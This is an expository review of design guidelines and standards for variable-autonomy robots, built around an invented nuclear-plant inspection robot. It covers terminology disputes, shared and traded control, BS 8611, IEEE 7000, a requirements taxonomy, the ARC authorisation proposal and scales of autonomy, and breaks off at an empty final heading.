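# Design guidelines for variable-autonomy robots: the lack of consensus and its effect on trust, robustness and compliance

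## What variable autonomy is and what designers disagree about

A robot with variable autonomy changes its level of autonomy during operation in response to context. The level of autonomy is how much of the sensing, planning and acting in a task the robot does without a person. It ranges from remote control, where a person drives the robot, to full autonomy, where the robot does the whole job alone. Many robots always operate at the level their designers chose. A robot with variable autonomy might change levels because the radio link has got worse, the operator has too much to do, or the next part of the job needs human judgement.

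Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues (2024), in *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics*, based this definition on 42 papers published between 2010 and 2021. They chose these from 732 search results, giving priority to well-ranked venues and much-cited work, so the 42 represent the more prominent research in the field. The definition has two main conditions. The level of autonomy must change while the robot is operating, which excludes a robot that a technician reconfigures between jobs, and the change must respond to something in the context. Reinmund and colleagues deliberately left open who makes the change, to connect lines of research that different vocabularies had kept apart. *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (2025), which describes a planner for robots that take apart electric-vehicle batteries, gives a similar definition. It lists the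 operator's workload, the phase of the mission and the robot's own condition among the reasons for a change.

Researchers study variable autonomy for largely the same reasons. Autonomy reduces the operator's workload and compensates for gaps in situation awareness, their grasp of what the robot and its surroundings are doing and will do next. People cope better than robots with complex and uncertain environments. Designers hope to get both advantages by giving control to the person or the robot, whichever suits the situation better.

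### An inspection robot in a nuclear plant

An operator in a distant control room might use a tracked robot with three levels of autonomy to inspect pipes and valves in a nuclear plant. In remote driving, the operator steers the robot with a joystick and a camera feed. In shared control, the operator still steers, but software adjusts the path to avoid obstacles. In autonomous navigation, the operator picks a destination and the robot finds its own way there.

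The robot is invented, but the setting is realistic. The robots sent in after the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant had various autonomous capabilities, but their users drove them entirely by remote control. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) attributes this to a lack of trust in autonomous systems, which it describes as typical of industries where mistakes have serious consequences. Remote driving is also demanding. *A mini-review on mobile manipulators with Variable Autonomy* (2025) cites conversations, which it calls anecdotal, with operators in Japan who were preparing for a deployment at Fukushima. They said the work requires alertness, concentration and quick adaptation because the surroundings are uncertain, the tasks are repetitive and communications are slow. The obvious response is to automate the repetitive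 parts and leave the rest to a person.

### Shared control and traded control

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles, distinguishes two ways for a person and a computer to divide a robot's work. They can share control, with both active at the same time, or trade it by taking turns. The inspection robot's middle level is shared control. The operator trades control when they let go of the joystick and send the robot to a valve by itself.

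Only trading control changes the level of autonomy. A robot that always runs in shared control has fixed autonomy, however its software blends the two inputs. Shared control may still be one of the levels of a robot with variable autonomy, as it is for the inspection robot.

A user study of a telepresence robot, *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025), compared the two. In one condition, the robot drove itself until the user pressed a button and took over the steering. In the other, the user's joystick input altered the robot's path as it drove. The two conditions gave similar outcomes, so this seemingly basic distinction may make little difference to users. However, the result may not hold for steering among contaminated pipework, where there is much less room for error.

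*Shared Control/Autonomy* (Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "shared control" to work on space robots at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s, so Sheridan and Verplank did not coin it. The paper dates "shared autonomy" to about twenty years later, when German researchers used it for a robot experiment in space. A third term, "adjustable autonomy", took hold around a 1999 symposium of the AI society AAAI. The symposium's co-chairs defined it as changing an agent's level of autonomy to fit the situation, and said that either the human or the agent could start the change.

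### One idea under six names

Of the 42 papers that Reinmund and colleagues reviewed, 30 explicitly define variable autonomy, and they use six names for it. From most to least common, these are adjustable, adaptive, variable, sliding, adaptable and dynamic autonomy.

Some authors distinguish between the names for variable autonomy, but they disagree on the distinctions. For Valero-Gomez and colleagues, the operator has the initiative in adjustable autonomy, while in adaptive autonomy the level depends on the task and the context. Basich and colleagues use "adjustable autonomy" for a system's ability to change its own level as it carries out a plan, which is close to the reverse. Roehr and Shi treat sliding, adaptive and adjustable autonomy as the same thing, along with mixed-initiative control. At the 1999 symposium, adjustable autonomy included changes made by either the operator or the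 system, so the operator-only sense is a later narrowing that only part of the field adopted. "Sliding autonomy" is also used inconsistently, since *A mini-review on mobile manipulators with Variable Autonomy* reserves it for systems in which only the machine changes the level.

"Shared control" may be the term used least consistently. An earlier survey by Selvaggio and colleagues used it for systems in which a person adjusts the level of autonomy by hand, and "shared autonomy" for systems that adjust the level automatically. Neither definition matches what Sheridan and Verplank meant by shared control. The 2026 survey by Hagenow and colleagues, which Selvaggio co-wrote, uses the two terms interchangeably because the ideas and the literature overlap so much. It also classes traded control as one approach within shared control, with 12 of its 195 papers under that heading, although the 1978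 report had contrasted shared and traded control.

Researchers disagree on whether shared control belongs to variable autonomy. Reinmund and colleagues say that shared control alone does not qualify. The 2025 mini-review treats it as one of two main branches of variable autonomy. Theodorou, Chiou and colleagues (2024) also include it in the field in *Variable autonomy for human-robot teaming*. *Exploring Large Language Models to Facilitate Variable Autonomy for Human-Robot Teaming* (2023) describes variable autonomy as shared control with a dynamic component added.

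There are probably more than six names in use. Reinmund and colleagues searched databases for "autonomy" paired with words such as "variable", "adjustable" and "sliding", but not for "shared control" or "shared autonomy". Hagenow and colleagues found 195 papers under those two terms in five years of publications from three venues.

Researchers have tried to resolve this disagreement. Abbink and colleagues proposed a common framework for shared control in 2018. In *Variable Autonomy for Human-Robot Teaming (VAT)*, Chiou, Booth and colleagues (2023) announced a workshop whose aims included identifying and defining common terminology, methods, benchmarks and metrics. Reinmund and colleagues published their synthesis in 2024. The 2025 mini-review cites that synthesis but uses its own classification of the field, which suggests that publishing a definition is not enough to get others to adopt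 it.

The confusion has practical consequences for buyers. Suppose the plant orders an inspection robot with "adjustable autonomy". One supplier could deliver a robot that changes its level of autonomy only when the operator presses a switch, and another could deliver one whose software can take over the driving without the operator's input. Both would meet the order under some definition of the term in the literature.

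### Four design choices

Better vocabulary would not settle everything, because designers also build different things. Reinmund and colleagues sort the differences along four dimensions.

Initiative refers to who may change the level of autonomy, which can be only the person (human initiative), only the robot's software (system initiative), or either of them (mixed initiative). Specificity refers to what changes. Control may switch between fully manual and fully autonomous, move through levels in between, or change function by function as limits on what the robot may do are loosened or tightened. Flexibility refers to when the designers or the operator decide on the changes, which may be before the mission, during it, or partly at each stage. The trigger is the event or measurement that prompts a change, which may come from the task, the operator, the robot or the environment.

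Two teams could give the inspection robot the same three levels of autonomy and still produce robots that behave very differently. One team lets only the operator change the level, at points listed in the mission plan. The other lets the software switch to autonomous navigation whenever the radio signal falls below a threshold. If both robots lose the signal behind a thick concrete wall, the first stays where it is without instructions, while the second keeps driving with nobody steering. Both designs are defensible and fit the definition of variable autonomy.

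The list of dimensions is open to dispute. Like Reinmund and colleagues, Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021), in *Let Me Take Over*, ask which aspects of autonomy change, who changes them, and when. Under "why", they distinguish changes that prevent a problem from changes that correct one, whereas Reinmund and colleagues classify triggers by where they arise. They also ask whether the level of autonomy changes continuously or in steps, which Reinmund and colleagues include under specificity. The two lists are compatible, but a team that documents its robot against one will not necessarily have answered the questions in the other.

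### Trust, robustness and compliance

Design should aim for calibrated trust, which means relying on the robot as much as its performance warrants. An operator who trusts the inspection robot too much stops watching it, and one who trusts it too little keeps taking over with the joystick. Methnani and colleagues point out that either habit harms performance and can become a safety problem. *Overtrusting robots*, which sets out a research agenda on the subject, treats robots as especially likely to attract too much trust. At Fukushima, users tended to distrust the robots, but calling that distrust miscalibrated would require knowing how well the robots' autonomy would have worked in the wreckage.

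*Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) proposes that a team's concept of operations, the document that sets out who does what on a mission, should tie the level of autonomy to trust and the moral stakes. For example, an unreliable drone near civilians would have to drop to a lower level, while a slow rover mapping an empty building could keep full autonomy.

Robustness is the ability of the robot and its operators to keep performing acceptably under faults, delays and unforeseen conditions. The definition includes the operators because the team can fail even when the robot copes. For example, the inspection robot might lose its signal, drive itself to a spot with better reception and give control back to someone who does not know where it is. *A mini-review on mobile manipulators with Variable Autonomy* suggests that variable autonomy could help with slow connections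 by switching to software on board the robot when the delay grows. It also finds that research on mobile manipulators, robots with an arm on a moving base, often ignores communication delays or does not measure them.

Compliance means being able to show that the robot meets the laws and standards that apply to it. A robot that has never hurt anyone can still fail on compliance if its owner cannot show an inspector how it works or what it did. Compliance can also conflict with robustness. If the operator had to confirm every change of autonomy level, responsibility would be easy to establish, but the robot would be stuck at its current level whenever it lost contact with the operator.

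A designer's obligations depend on the type of document. A guideline is advice. A standard is a specification issued by a recognised body, and following it is usually voluntary, whereas a law is binding. Methnani and colleagues, who take their categories from the political scientist Mark Bovens, note that courts enforce legislation while professional bodies enforce codes of conduct and good design practice. Reinmund and colleagues' eleven recommendations for variable autonomy are guidelines. IEEE 7001, on the transparency of autonomous systems, is a standard, and the EU's data protection regulation is a law. These categories can overlap. For example, BS 8611, a British Standard on the ethical design of robots, has the word "guide" in its title.

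### Three links in one claim

Complaints about guidelines tend to carry a claim about harm. Methnani and colleagues, for example, argue that published guidelines for responsible AI rest on high-level statements without clear criteria for assessing a system, and that this makes effective control harder. Applied to robots with variable autonomy and written out in full, the claim has three links:

1. No agreed guidelines exist for designing these robots.
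2. As a result, designs differ from one another or leave things out.
3. As a result of that, trust, robustness and compliance suffer.

Many guidelines could exist without designers agreeing on which to use. Establishing that there is no consensus would require checking which guidelines designers, buyers and regulators actually follow, and where the candidates contradict one another or leave gaps. Published research offers some evidence. Reinmund and colleagues identify the lack of a clear discussion of design guidelines as a gap in the field, and in 2026 Hagenow and colleagues still found no unified benchmarks for evaluating shared control. This evidence covers only research, though, and a company that makes inspection robots may have in-house rules that it never publishes.

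Differences between designs are easy to find, but it is much harder to show that missing guidelines caused them. The 42 papers include 13 on search and rescue and 9 on military uses, and the machines range from self-driving cars to drones, so their designs should differ whatever guidelines exist. Useful evidence would compare robots built for the same job under the same operating conditions and record why each team chose its design. Omissions are better evidence than differences, because fewer of them can be explained by a different task. Methnani and colleagues (2024) report in *Who's in charge here?* that the literature on variable autonomy mostly overlooks transparency and explainability, or does not consider them explicitly. Yet general AI guidelines had recommended transparency for years. The 2021 paper cites a review of 84 policy documents, 73 of which promote it. The gap therefore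 persisted despite plenty of advice, so either the advice was too general to use or robot designers were not reading it.

The effects of poor design are often confused with the effects of lacking agreed guidelines. According to the 2024 survey, poor or badly timed changes of autonomy level can lead to errors, conflicts over control, frustration and eventually disuse. This could be true whether or not designers had agreed on guidelines. Similarly, in *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (2021), operators came to trust a mixed-initiative robot more over several interactions, but this is evidence about that robot and the effect of practice, not about the effect of consensus. The study also calls for a framework to measure the different dimensions of trust, without which it is hard to compare trust across designs.

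To learn whether guidelines affect the outcomes, researchers would need to compare robots designed from a common guideline with robots designed without one, using the same tasks and measures. For the inspection robot, they could give several teams the same brief but only some of them the guideline, then test every design with plant operators and a deliberately bad radio link. It would be easier to compare robots built before and after an industry adopts a common standard, but sensors and software usually improve over the same years, which could also explain any difference.

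## Choosing guidelines to design from

A team building the inspection robot can choose from at least six documents today, none of which is a law. Two are standards, BS 8611 on the ethical hazards of robots and IEEE 7000 on building human values into the design of any system. Two are sets of guidelines by academic researchers. The older set covers shared control, and the other, by Reinmund and colleagues, is the only one of the six documents written specifically for variable-autonomy robots. The last two appeared in 2026 and are a catalogue of requirements for human-robot teams and a company's proposal for authorising robots one site at a time.

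Narrower standards address individual design decisions. ISO/IEC TS 8200 covers control over AI systems, IEEE 7009 covers failing safely, IEEE 7001 covers transparency, and ISO 10218 covers the safety of industrial robots. SAE J3016 defines levels of automation for road vehicles. EU law adds binding duties. A team would use these alongside a broader document, because none of them covers the whole design.

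### Eleven guidelines for variable autonomy

Seven of Reinmund and colleagues' guidelines concern the design process and four concern the robot. They would apply to the inspection robot roughly as follows.

| Guideline | On the inspection robot | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Select ethical robotics principles | The team adopts a published list and returns to it throughout the project | Which list, and what to do when two principles clash |
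| 2. Determine the objectives of the robotic system | The goals include the operator's well-being as well as pipes inspected per shift | How much performance to give up for the other goals |
| 3. Identify relevant stakeholders beyond users | Maintenance crews and safety inspectors join the operator on the list | When the list is long enough |
| 4. Conduct ethical risk assessment | The team works through the hazards in BS 8611 | How much risk is acceptable |
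| 5. Sample representative participants from stakeholder populations | Plant operators try the robot, instead of students or team members | How many, and how closely they must match the workforce |
| 6. Create study design with stakeholder input | Operators help choose the test site and the tasks | Who decides when operators and engineers disagree |
| 7. Develop holistic evaluation plan | The team uses validated measures of workload, situation awareness and trust, and interviews operators | What score is good enough |
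| 8. Match initiative to context | The team decides whether the operator, the software or both may change the level | Which contexts call for which arrangement |
| 9. Support specific control modes | The robot has levels between manual and autonomous, or separate settings for each function | How many levels, and which ones |
| 10. Enable flexible autonomy changes | The mission plan fixes the level near sensitive equipment, and the operator can adjust it elsewhere | Which changes to fix in advance |
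| 11. Select appropriate triggers | The team considers what personal or confidential data each trigger would collect | What reading should set off a change |

An assessor could use the team's records to check whether it followed the seven process guidelines, such as by carrying out a risk assessment or recruiting real plant operators. But a team could follow all seven and still build a robot that hands over control badly.

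*RE-centric Recommendations for the Development of Trustworthy(er) Autonomous Systems* (2023) reviewed the literature and found that ethical guidelines for AI differ in the principles they cover and in what they call them. For robots, designers could use the list in Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues' *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (2025), which came out of a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. The list includes dignity, autonomy, privacy and safety, but the participants did not rank them. It therefore does not establish which comes first when an operator's freedom to take the joystick conflicts with the safety of someone standing near the robot.

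The four product guidelines affect the robot directly, but they are very general. Guideline 8 describes trade-offs between human control, efficiency and consistency, with the choice depending on context. Guideline 9 favours intermediate levels or function-by-function control, although none of the 42 reviewed papers compared intermediate levels with a simple switch between manual and autonomous. Fixing changes in advance suits safety-critical work but makes the robot rigid, so Guideline 10 suggests a mixture. Guideline 11 is mostly about privacy and security. It does not cover a signal-strength trigger that fires too late, which might be a bigger worry in a nuclear plant.

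Reinmund and colleagues argue that their guidelines are not speculative, because robotics projects have already applied several of them. Researchers studying accidents with autonomous vehicles consulted insurers, engineers, pedestrians and cycling groups, and another team used BS 8611 to assess a disinfecting robot in an Irish hospital. The examples for the product guidelines are the technical papers that inspired them. Guidelines 2, 5 and 7 have no examples. The examples show that the advice is practicable, but not that following it makes a robot better, since none includes a comparison with a robot designed without it.

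### BS 8611 and ethical hazards

Guideline 4 refers the team to BS 8611, which the British Standards Institution (BSI) first published in 2016. The current edition, BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2023), replaced the first on 27 March 2023. It covers ethical hazards in industrial, personal care, service and medical robots, and is meant for designers, managers, operators and systems integrators. *RoboTed* (2020), a case study in ethical risk assessment, quotes the definition of an ethical hazard as "a potential source of ethical harm" and gives deception, loss of trust, addiction and infringements of privacy as examples.

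The text costs more than €200, so for many readers the best guide to its approach is published accounts of the 2016 edition. These accounts may be out of date on the most important parts, the ethical guidelines and the advice on verification. Those were in Clauses 5 and 7 of the 2016 edition, and according to BSI (2023), the revision changed both clauses and Table 1.

The trade article *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017) reproduces one row of the old table of hazards. The hazard is a robot placing inappropriate trust in a human, and the risk is malign or inadequate human control. The suggested mitigation is a model of appropriate human control, with a comment that the robot should be able to reach a safe state. The inspection robot might therefore refuse a joystick command that would drive it into a pipe. The row does not specify how bad a command must be before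 the robot refuses it, or who can overrule the refusal.

The old edition also had a general principle that a robot's ethical risk should not exceed that of a human operator performing the same action. This is awkward to apply to variable autonomy because the human in the comparison could be an inspector walking through the plant or an operator driving the robot from a control room, and the risks are very different. According to a summary on Austria-Forum, the assessment should also consider failures of the control system and possible reconfiguration of the robot. This is the closest thing in these accounts to a change of autonomy level.

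BS 8611 is a weak basis for compliance. The foreword to the 2016 edition ruled out claims of compliance because the document was guidance, not a specification. A supplier who printed "complies with BS 8611" on the inspection robot's data sheet would have been misusing it. The current edition is still called a guide. While preparing it, BSI warned on its project page for *BS 8611 Robots and robotic devices* that the proposed mitigations might not be enough in every scenario.

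The list of hazards in BS 8611 is not complete either. Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2024), in *EHAZOP*, adapted a technique from safety engineering in which participants take each function of a robot and ask what would happen if the robot did it earlier, later, more or less than the user expects. They tried it on Ari, a humanoid assistive robot, and two of the hazards they found were missing from the standard. In one, the robot wrongly tells users that they seem lonely, and they start to doubt their own feelings. In the other, its prompts change what users associate with socialising.

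They also asked what would happen if Ari had more autonomy than the user realised. It might learn when the user did not want monitoring and stop, while the user believed it was still watching. They classed this as deception. Similar questions could be asked about the inspection robot, such as what would happen if the software took over earlier, or gave back control later, than the operator expected. This was only a proof of concept, though. The five participants were the paper's own authors, no prospective users took part, and there was no comparison session without the technique.

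### IEEE 7000 and values in design

Unlike BS 8611, which lists hazards, IEEE 7000 sets out a procedure for finding out what people care about. Its publisher, the engineers' association IEEE (2021), lists it as active and offers the text for free. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC adopted it the following year as ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022). It applies to all kinds of products, and one of its examples is a manufacturer building a care robot for a nursing home.

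Under IEEE 7000, a team first works out how and where people will use the system. It then asks those affected which values matter to them, ranks those values and turns them into "ethical value requirements". The design has to meet these requirements, and the team keeps records that link each design choice to a value.

Suppose the plant's operators rank staying in control above everything else. The team could then require that the software never change the autonomy level without the operators' consent. At another plant, maintenance workers might rank their own safety first, and the team there could design software that takes over from an inattentive operator. Both teams could conform to IEEE 7000, because it does not prescribe what is ethical. The standard would make their reasons easier to examine without making their robots more alike.

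The standard also leaves safety, security and health largely to other documents. It works best for a known context, so it suits a robot for one nuclear plant better than a general-purpose platform that customers will adapt. Conforming to it does not establish compliance with any law. Its annex on control over AI systems is informative, which means it contains no requirements.

### Guidelines for shared control

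In 2018, researchers working on cars, surgical robots, brain-machine interfaces and learning complained of "little consensus in guidelines" for designing and evaluating shared control. Abbink, Carlson and colleagues responded with a definition and three axioms in *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (2018). Hagenow and colleagues still cited the paper in 2026 as a source of design and evaluation guidelines.

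The first axiom, on communication, is that the person and the robot should each perceive directly how the other's intentions are changing, without waiting to see how the machine moves. On the inspection robot, the joystick could push back against the operator's hand as the software steers away from a pipe. If the two disagree, the operator should have enough time and ability to influence what the robot does. A tester could check whether the operator feels the push before the robot swerves. Over a slow radio link, however, a push that depends on the robot's sensors would arrive late, so the axiom may be hardest to satisfy where remote operators need it most.

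According to the second axiom, shared control is most useful for safety where conditions can change quickly beyond what the designers planned for and the person has to adapt just as quickly. It is most useful for performance where the person's abilities are the main limit and the robot can make up for them. Abbink and colleagues add that designers should make the robot's limitations explicit and use them to shape how it communicates with the operator.

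These guidelines cover only part of what the inspection robot does. Abbink and colleagues exclude traded control from their definition, so the axioms apply to the robot's middle level but not to the moment when the operator lets go of the joystick. They say trading control may be preferable when the system can reliably identify every situation that needs a person and can warn the operator early enough to respond, but they give no figure for how early that is.

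The evidence for preferring shared control was also limited. Abbink and colleagues acknowledged that researchers, including themselves, had usually compared it with manual control. These comparisons cannot show whether shared control avoids the known problems of traded control, such as loss of situation awareness and overreliance.

The third axiom concerns evaluation.

### A catalogue of existing requirements

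Standards bodies and government agencies have written many detailed requirements that bear on variable autonomy, but these are scattered across documents about spacecraft, aircraft and factories. In July 2026, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center and the University of Manchester tried to organise them in *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor et al., 2026). They started with 72 sources and kept 14, including documents from NASA, ISO and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Two researchers independently picked out the requirements, agreeing on 87% at first, and ended up with 361. They sorted these into 6 broad categories and 21 narrower ones, and interviewed five experts about the result.

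They then tested the categories on 448 requirements from 19 other sources. Of these, 412 fitted one of the 21 narrower categories. The other 36 fitted only a broad one, and some of them concerned monitoring the robot's performance, which none of the narrower categories covered.

Some of the quoted requirements are much more definite than the guidelines above. A NASA standard requires the system to notify the operator of mode changes in safety-critical operations. An ISO standard allows autonomous operation to resume after a detected failure only when someone deliberately restarts it from outside the shared workspace. A tester could quickly check the inspection robot against either. Others only sound definite, such as the FAA's advice to introduce adaptive automation when the user "ignores a critical amount of information". The quoted text does not specify how much is critical.

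The catalogue has few requirements for the most difficult parts of variable autonomy. Of the 448 requirements in the second set, 1 covers recovery from failure, 3 cover starting or restarting the system, and 4 cover overriding it or shutting it down. Mavridou and colleagues regard this as a real gap in specifications. The first set has more, with 11 on failure recovery and 11 on override and shutdown, so part of the gap may come from the choice of sources. Of the 448 requirements, 164 came from manufacturing. Most of the sources were in English and from Western organisations, and nuclear plants were not among the six fields sampled. The number of requirements is also a poor measure of their quality, since one precise rule on failure recovery could be more useful than ten vague ones.

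The experts pointed out that most of the requirements are written for cases where authority passes from the person to the robot. But they described situations in which the robot must guide or temporarily override the person, especially under time pressure. The taxonomy also does not fully cover a team's ability to anticipate a change of authority.

### What a robot can do and what it may do

All the documents so far concern how to build the robot, not who allows it to use a given level of autonomy at a given site. In *ARC*, a proposal from the company Wybe Labs, Eide and Holt (2026) argue that people wrongly treat a successful demonstration as permission. A robot that can open a valve may not be authorised to open that valve in that plant.

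ARC (Autonomous Robotics Compliance) has three layers. The first tests the AI model with ASIMOV-Agentic, a set of physical safety tests from Google DeepMind. In the second, an independent body assesses the complete robot on eight abilities, such as correcting its own errors and recognising when it should not act. In the third, the site operator and a named responsible person authorise one robot for one class of task at one site. Wybe Labs devised the second and third layers, so it has an interest in their adoption.

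Levels in the third layer run from A0, remote operation, to A5, full autonomy without supervision. ARC deliberately provides no route to approval for A5. A robot that physically assists people cannot go above A2, supervised autonomy, and one that learns on site cannot go above A3. The inspection robot works in an industrial setting and touches nobody, so it could go higher, but approval to inspect pipes would not allow it to open valves.

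Under the proposal's fallback ladder, when something goes wrong, the robot secures anything it is holding, announces its status, withdraws to a safe position, notifies the responsible person and waits. A minor injury or near-miss automatically suspends the robot's authorisation and lowers its level by one.

To earn A3 in an institution such as a care home, a robot would need at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours. It would also need to follow the fallback ladder correctly at least 98% of the time and have no unresolved incident at or above the level of a near-miss. Eide and Holt describe these figures as informed but unvalidated proposals. Validation matters because a robot could pass or fail the intervention limit by chance. Over 400 hours, the limit allows one intervention. If interventions occur independently at a steady rate, a robot that needs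 them twice as often as permitted would still pass about 41% of the time, and one exactly at the limit would fail about 26% of the time.

The intervention limit is also poorly suited to variable autonomy. ARC counts interventions attributable to the robot's behaviour. If the inspection robot asks the operator to take over at every awkward valve, as its designers intended, an assessor might count each request against it. This would reward a robot that continues when it should hand over control.

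ARC has not been adopted as a standard. The comment period for its third layer closed on 30 November 2026, and the scoring method for its second layer is still incomplete. Its main evidence is a 2025 test in which every leading AI model tested violated safety constraints at a rate of at least 30%. Newer models have since overtaken those in the test, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. But the case for separating capability from permission does not depend on that figure, because someone would still have to decide where even a flawless robot may work.

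### Where the guidance is missing, in conflict or unused

The table below compares the documents on the decisions that the inspection robot's designers face. "Names" means a document mentions the matter but gives no test for it. "Criterion" means it sets a condition that a robot could pass or fail, even if nobody has validated the condition. The column for Mavridou and colleagues is based on the requirements they quote from other documents. IEEE 7000 has no column because its criteria would come from each project's own analysis of values.

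| Decision | Reinmund and colleagues | BS 8611 (2023) | Abbink and colleagues | Mavridou and colleagues | Eide and Holt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of autonomy | Names | Unknown | Names | Names | Criterion |
| Who may change the level | Names | Unknown | Silent | Criterion | Names (authorised level only) |
| What triggers a change | Names | Unknown | Names | Names | Criterion (authorised level only) |
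| Handing over control | Names | Unknown | Names | Names | Names |
| Fallback | Silent | Unknown (2016: names) | Silent | Criterion | Criterion |
| Showing who is in control | Silent | Unknown | Criterion (shared control only) | Criterion | Names |
| Keeping trust calibrated | Names | Unknown (2016: names) | Names | Names | Silent |
| Meeting legal requirements | Names | Unknown (2016: names) | Silent | Silent | Names |
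| Recording who was in control | Names | Unknown | Silent | Names | Names |
| Testing the design | Names | Unknown (2016: names) | Names | Silent | Criterion |

The clearest gap is in handing over control. Every openly available document mentions it, but none specifies how much warning the operator needs or how to check that the operator is ready. They also give no criteria for calibrated trust or for records of who was in control. The narrower standards may fill some of these gaps. For now, the team could sensibly take its list of decisions from Reinmund and colleagues and its first criteria from the NASA and ISO requirements. It would have to set most of the numbers itself, and another team doing the same would probably choose different ones.

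The documents conflict over what should happen when a robot reaches its limits, for example when it meets debris it cannot interpret. Under Abbink and colleagues' approach, the operator would already be steering with the robot and would take a larger part. Under ARC, the robot would withdraw to a safe position and wait for someone to intervene. A NASA requirement in the catalogue allows the robot either to take protective action or to ask the operator to take over. Each approach could be reasonable, but an operator who moved between robots built to different documents would have to remember how each one behaves in an emergency.

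The guidelines also conflict over whether the human or the software has authority. Mavridou and colleagues class the choice of autonomy level as led by the human, and quote a requirement that the operator can always override the automation. But the FAA advice they place under that choice is for automation to step in when the user is missing information, which implies that the software can act first.

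Some guidance exists but goes unused, at least in research. Most of the studies that Reinmund and colleagues reviewed used their own measures of workload and trust, although validated ones were available. Two years or more after Abbink and colleagues published guidelines for evaluation, 41 of the 195 papers in Hagenow and colleagues' survey had fewer than two participants, usually because there was no formal user study. NASA's rule on announcing mode changes has also had little visible influence. Only 6 of the 448 requirements in Mavridou and colleagues' second set concern such announcements, and none comes from aviation, emergency response or healthcare.

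## Describing the robot's levels of autonomy

Before deciding when the inspection robot should change its level of autonomy, the team has to list the levels and write down what the operator and the software each do at every level. A supplier given only the names "remote driving", "shared control" and "autonomous navigation" could not tell, for example, whether the software may stop the robot during remote driving, or who decides in shared control whether a dark shape on the camera feed is a pipe.

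Researchers have been publishing scales for describing a robot's autonomy since 1978, and new ones still appear. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces* (2026), a study of robots that people control with brain signals and eye movements, defines three levels. At the middle level, "shared autonomy", the user picks a landmark and the robot drives there by itself. The inspection robot's highest level works the same way.

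### Four scales of autonomy

Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels describe how a person and a computer decide on an action. At level 1, the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4, the computer offers a full set of options, a shortlist or a single suggestion. At level 5, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it in time. At levels 7 to 9, the computer acts and then informs the person every time (level 7), only if asked (level 8), or only if it decides to (level 9). At level 10, it ignores the person.

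This familiar list is condensed. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) point out in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that the original table ran to three pages and had separate columns for what the human and the computer do. It covered only "a single elemental decisive step", such as choosing which way to go round a pipe. Later researchers applied the levels to whole missions, and Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken them more seriously than expected.

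*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function has its own level of automation, so a description of a robot's autonomy gives four levels instead of one. For example, the inspection robot's software could collect and analyse nearly all the sensor data while the operator chooses the action.

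Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model to give designers an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far, but it may not be reliable enough for that. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a critique by Kaber, agree that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions can differ from what happens in practice. The team can still use the four functions to describe its robot, but should not rely on them to predict how well operators will perform.

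In *Toward a Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2014), Beer, Fisk and Rogers designed ten levels of autonomy specifically for robots. They divide every task into sensing, planning and acting, and state what the person and the robot contribute to each. In batch processing, for example, the person and the robot both sense the surroundings, the person sets the goals and makes the plan, and the robot carries it out.

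The fourth scale, from *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007), has separate axes for the complexity of a robot's mission and environment, as well as one for how little it depends on people. A robot scores highest if it completes complicated missions in difficult surroundings without help. During the project, the working group renamed its central concept from "levels of autonomy" to "contextual autonomous capability", because a robot that is capable in one setting can be helpless in another.

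ALFUS came closer than the other three to being an agreed scale. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology sponsored the work, which involved 17 workshops from 2003 onwards and aimed for consensus among government laboratories, developers and users. By 2007, two ASTM International standards were using its terminology. Even so, Beer, Fisk and Rogers published a different scale in 2014.

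### The shared-control level on three scales

Three of the scales classify the inspection robot's middle level, where the software corrects the operator's steering, as follows.

| Scale | Classification | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Level 1 for choosing the direction; level 7 for swerving round a pipe, if the software always informs the operator | That the operator and the software steer at the same time |
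| Beer, Fisk and Rogers | Assisted teleoperation, the third of ten levels | Whether the operator finds out about a swerve |
| ALFUS | Low independence from people; the other two ratings depend on the mission and the room | Who acts when the robot gets close to a pipe |

The first scale assigns two levels because steering and swerving are separate decisions. Averaging them to level 4 would be wrong, since at level 4 the computer only makes a suggestion. If the joystick did not push back and no message appeared, the swerve would be level 8, 9 or 10 instead of 7, even though the robot would move in exactly the same way.

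Beer, Fisk and Rogers have two levels with "shared control" in their names, but neither matches the inspection robot's shared control. At both levels, the robot senses, plans and acts for itself. The person may step in with new goals at one level, and the robot may ask for help at the other. A plant that ordered "shared control" on this scale could receive something much closer to autonomous navigation.

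A robot's ALFUS score changes with its location. The same software could score higher in a damaged pump room than in an empty corridor, even with the same operator doing the same amount of steering. A higher score therefore does not necessarily mean less work for the operator.

Translating a requirement from one scale to another loses information. Suppose the plant specifies obstacle avoidance at Sheridan and Verplank's level 7, which lets the software swerve without asking but requires it to inform the operator. If a supplier translates this as "assisted teleoperation", the translation drops the requirement to inform the operator, and a robot that swerves without doing so would pass. An ALFUS requirement for low independence in a cluttered environment would lose both the permission to swerve and the requirement to inform, but it would specify the clutter. The other two scales leave that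 out, so a robot could meet the level 7 requirement in an empty corridor and fail among the pipework.

This constructed example shows how a buyer and a supplier could misunderstand each other. It doesn't show how often they do, which is hard to check because contracts for robots are rarely public.

### Objections to a single scale

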